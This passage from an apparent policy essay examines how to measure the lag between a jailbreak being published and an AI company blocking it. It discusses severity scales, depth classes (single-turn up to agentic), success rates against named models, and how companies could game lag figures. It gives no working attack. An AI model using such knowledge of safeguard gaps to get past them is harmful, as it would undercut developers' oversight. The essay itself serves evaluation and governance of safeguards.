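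They leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, because the company probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. A 20-day lag might therefore be acceptable for a weapon that takes months to build but much too long for a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

An outside lag study could check some of these assumptions but not others.

| Assumption or input | What an outside study could find |
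|---|---|
| Safeguards updated every 24 hours | Whether published jailbreaks stop working within about a day |
| Dangerous deployments corrected within a month | Whether a severe jailbreak still works after 30 days, but not when the company recognised the danger |
| Patching also stops edited jailbreaks | The success rate of variants after the fix |
| Number of attackers and their patience | Nothing |
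| Damage from a successful attack | Nothing |

The same limits apply to the exposure calculation. An outside team can measure the lag and the success rate, but the company's logs contain the best evidence of how often people tried the jailbreak and what they asked for. A post's view count is a poor substitute for the number of attempts, because most viewers never try the prompt.

Even so, checking patching speed would be useful. If a company's safety case assumed daily patching and outsiders found that jailbreaks typically lasted ten days, the company could be greatly overestimating how much work an attacker has to do.

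### Severity levels without deadlines

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The sum of a jailbreak's scores on four measures determines its initial level.

| Measure | What raises the score |
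|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works for more targets, tasks or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain it more easily |

A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, the top of the scale, while one that produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

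A jailbreak's level can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. In another of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but rates CJS-0 today.

Anthropic gives no response time for any level, and its separate promise to act immediately on the most severe jailbreaks sets no deadline either.

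Lags should still be reported by severity, because an overall average can make a company look faster even when it is slower to fix severe jailbreaks. Suppose two companies each face 10 severe jailbreaks and 30 minor ones. One fixes the severe ones in 2 days and the minor ones in 60, for an average lag of 45.5 days. The other fixes every jailbreak in 10 days. The second company looks more than four times as fast on average, although it leaves the severe jailbreaks working five times as long.

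The team should set each jailbreak's severity level on the day the jailbreak is published. Anthropic can raise a level above its initial score but not lower it, and one possible reason for raising it is that a fix will take a long time. If the team used the final level, jailbreaks with slow fixes would move into the severe groups, and the company would look slower at fixing severe jailbreaks partly because of how the team had sorted them.

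Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, so a study of biological jailbreaks would need a different one. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a more general rating system modelled on the one used for software flaws.

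*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, proposes measuring a jailbreak's depth, which Anthropic's scale doesn't list separately. Depth is lowest for jailbreaks that work in a single exchange, higher for those that work over longer conversations, and highest for those that work while a model carries out a long task by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a single-exchange jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents' tasks within days. A company could block one form before the other, so a lag study should test them separately.

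### Why lag would make a bad target

If a company had to reduce its lag, the easiest way would be to block only the exact text of each published jailbreak. If a third of the people using the jailbreak then switched to a variant, exposure would fall by only two thirds, and the remaining third would continue indefinitely while the company reported a lag of a few hours.

A company could also shorten its measured lag by blocking too much. Anthropic can adjust the size of Fable 5's safety margin, and a company under pressure could widen such a margin after every report and never narrow it again.

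Companies also have good reasons to leave some jailbreaks open. Engineers who work on a jailbreak that reveals nothing new have less time for a dangerous one, and each fix risks blocking legitimate work. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar argument for severity scores like CVSS, the standard one for software flaws. Such scores help organisations decide what to fix first when they can never fix everything.

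According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google objects more broadly to treating jailbreaks like software flaws. It considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, a lag of months might reflect careful work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for the classes of attack they tested, though a quick classifier update may leave an underlying weakness in the model.

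Few published jailbreaks may work on a very robust model, which would leave almost no lags to measure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives a single attack a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If only two published jailbreaks worked on a model in a year, there would be just a 50% chance that the true median lag lay between their lags.

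Better safeguards can even make the average lag longer. Suppose 20 published jailbreaks work on a model in its first year. The company fixes 18 easy ones in 2 days each and 2 hard ones in 40 days each, for an average of 5.8 days. The next year, the company's new safeguards stop all the easy jailbreaks before publication, but two hard ones still take 40 days each to fix. The average lag rises to 40 days, although total exposure, summed across jailbreaks, falls from 116 days to 80.

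A company could also try to improve its measured lag by keeping jailbreaks out of the sample. Strict secrecy agreements, for example, would mean that fewer jailbreaks are published and timed.

Reporting a few other measurements with the lag can reduce most of these problems. The invented results below cover only severe jailbreaks.

| Measurement | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks that worked on publication day | 12 | 3 |
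| Median lag for the published wording | 1 day | 9 days |
| Variants still working after 30 days | 65% | 10% |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked, before and after the fixes | 2%, then 7% | 2%, then 2.5% |

Company A has the shorter lag, but B looks better on every other measure. The measures are harder to game together because a company that blocks only exact wordings leaves more variants working, and one that blocks too broadly refuses more harmless requests. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) similarly scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

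Severity is the easiest of these measures to manipulate. Companies mostly grade jailbreaks themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. A company could make its lag for severe jailbreaks look shorter by grading the ones it was slow to block as minor. An independent expert should do the grading, preferably before the company has blocked the jailbreak.

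### Who could produce the figure?

The company already has most of the dates. It could publish them in a register like the one described in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, which covers software flaws that Anthropic has reported to the software's maintainers. The entries have dates and cryptographic hashes, and Anthropic explains corrections, such as lower totals in November 2026 after it found duplicates. A register of jailbreaks could give a hash of each report, the date it arrived and the date of the fix, without revealing the prompt.

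However, companies may not want such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that documenting a model's risks could help people who sue the developer for negligence. A register showing that a company knew about a dangerous jailbreak for 60 days would be useful evidence in court.

Outside testers can work without the company's records. Gray Swan tests each new model release and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes its comparisons between models fairer, but it also means the tests can't show how a company responds to publication. A lag study would have to add published jailbreaks and test them between releases.

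Evaluators with inside access could combine the two kinds of evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. If the evaluators could see the right records, they could tell when a report arrived and when the fix reached customers. They might also be able to estimate how many people tried the jailbreak and what they asked for. Outsiders can't supply this information, which is necessary for the exposure calculation.

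How much the public learned would depend on the terms of access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and request delays. An evaluator could publish a company's lags only if the agreed scope covered the timing of fixes and the company didn't treat the dates as confidential.

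A public body could also collect the dates. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them with variants and test them on models across the industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026. It sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. This route depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

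On 5 December 2026, the Greek technology news site iGuRu reported a researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company didn't answer emails about it. The researcher and people from CERT had described several such methods in July. If the claim is right, the lag is already more than four months. But this is one person's account, and the severity of the jailbreak would matter as much as its age.

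No law or framework in force appears to require companies to report how long they take to block jailbreaks. Incident-reporting rules, such as those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but not for blocking jailbreaks. A published jailbreak with no known victims would normally fall outside these rules.

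A company could still set a maximum time for fixing critical jailbreaks in its safety framework, the document that explains how it will manage severe risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU code, gives companies sample language and placeholders to fill in. A time limit would also give the framework a numerical threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack such thresholds, as well as genuinely independent audits.

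According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI in August 2026 but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it covers response times. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, calls for a public scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, and for independent examiners inside the companies. If Congress adopted something like it, the examiners could check a company's repair dates against a deadline for each level.
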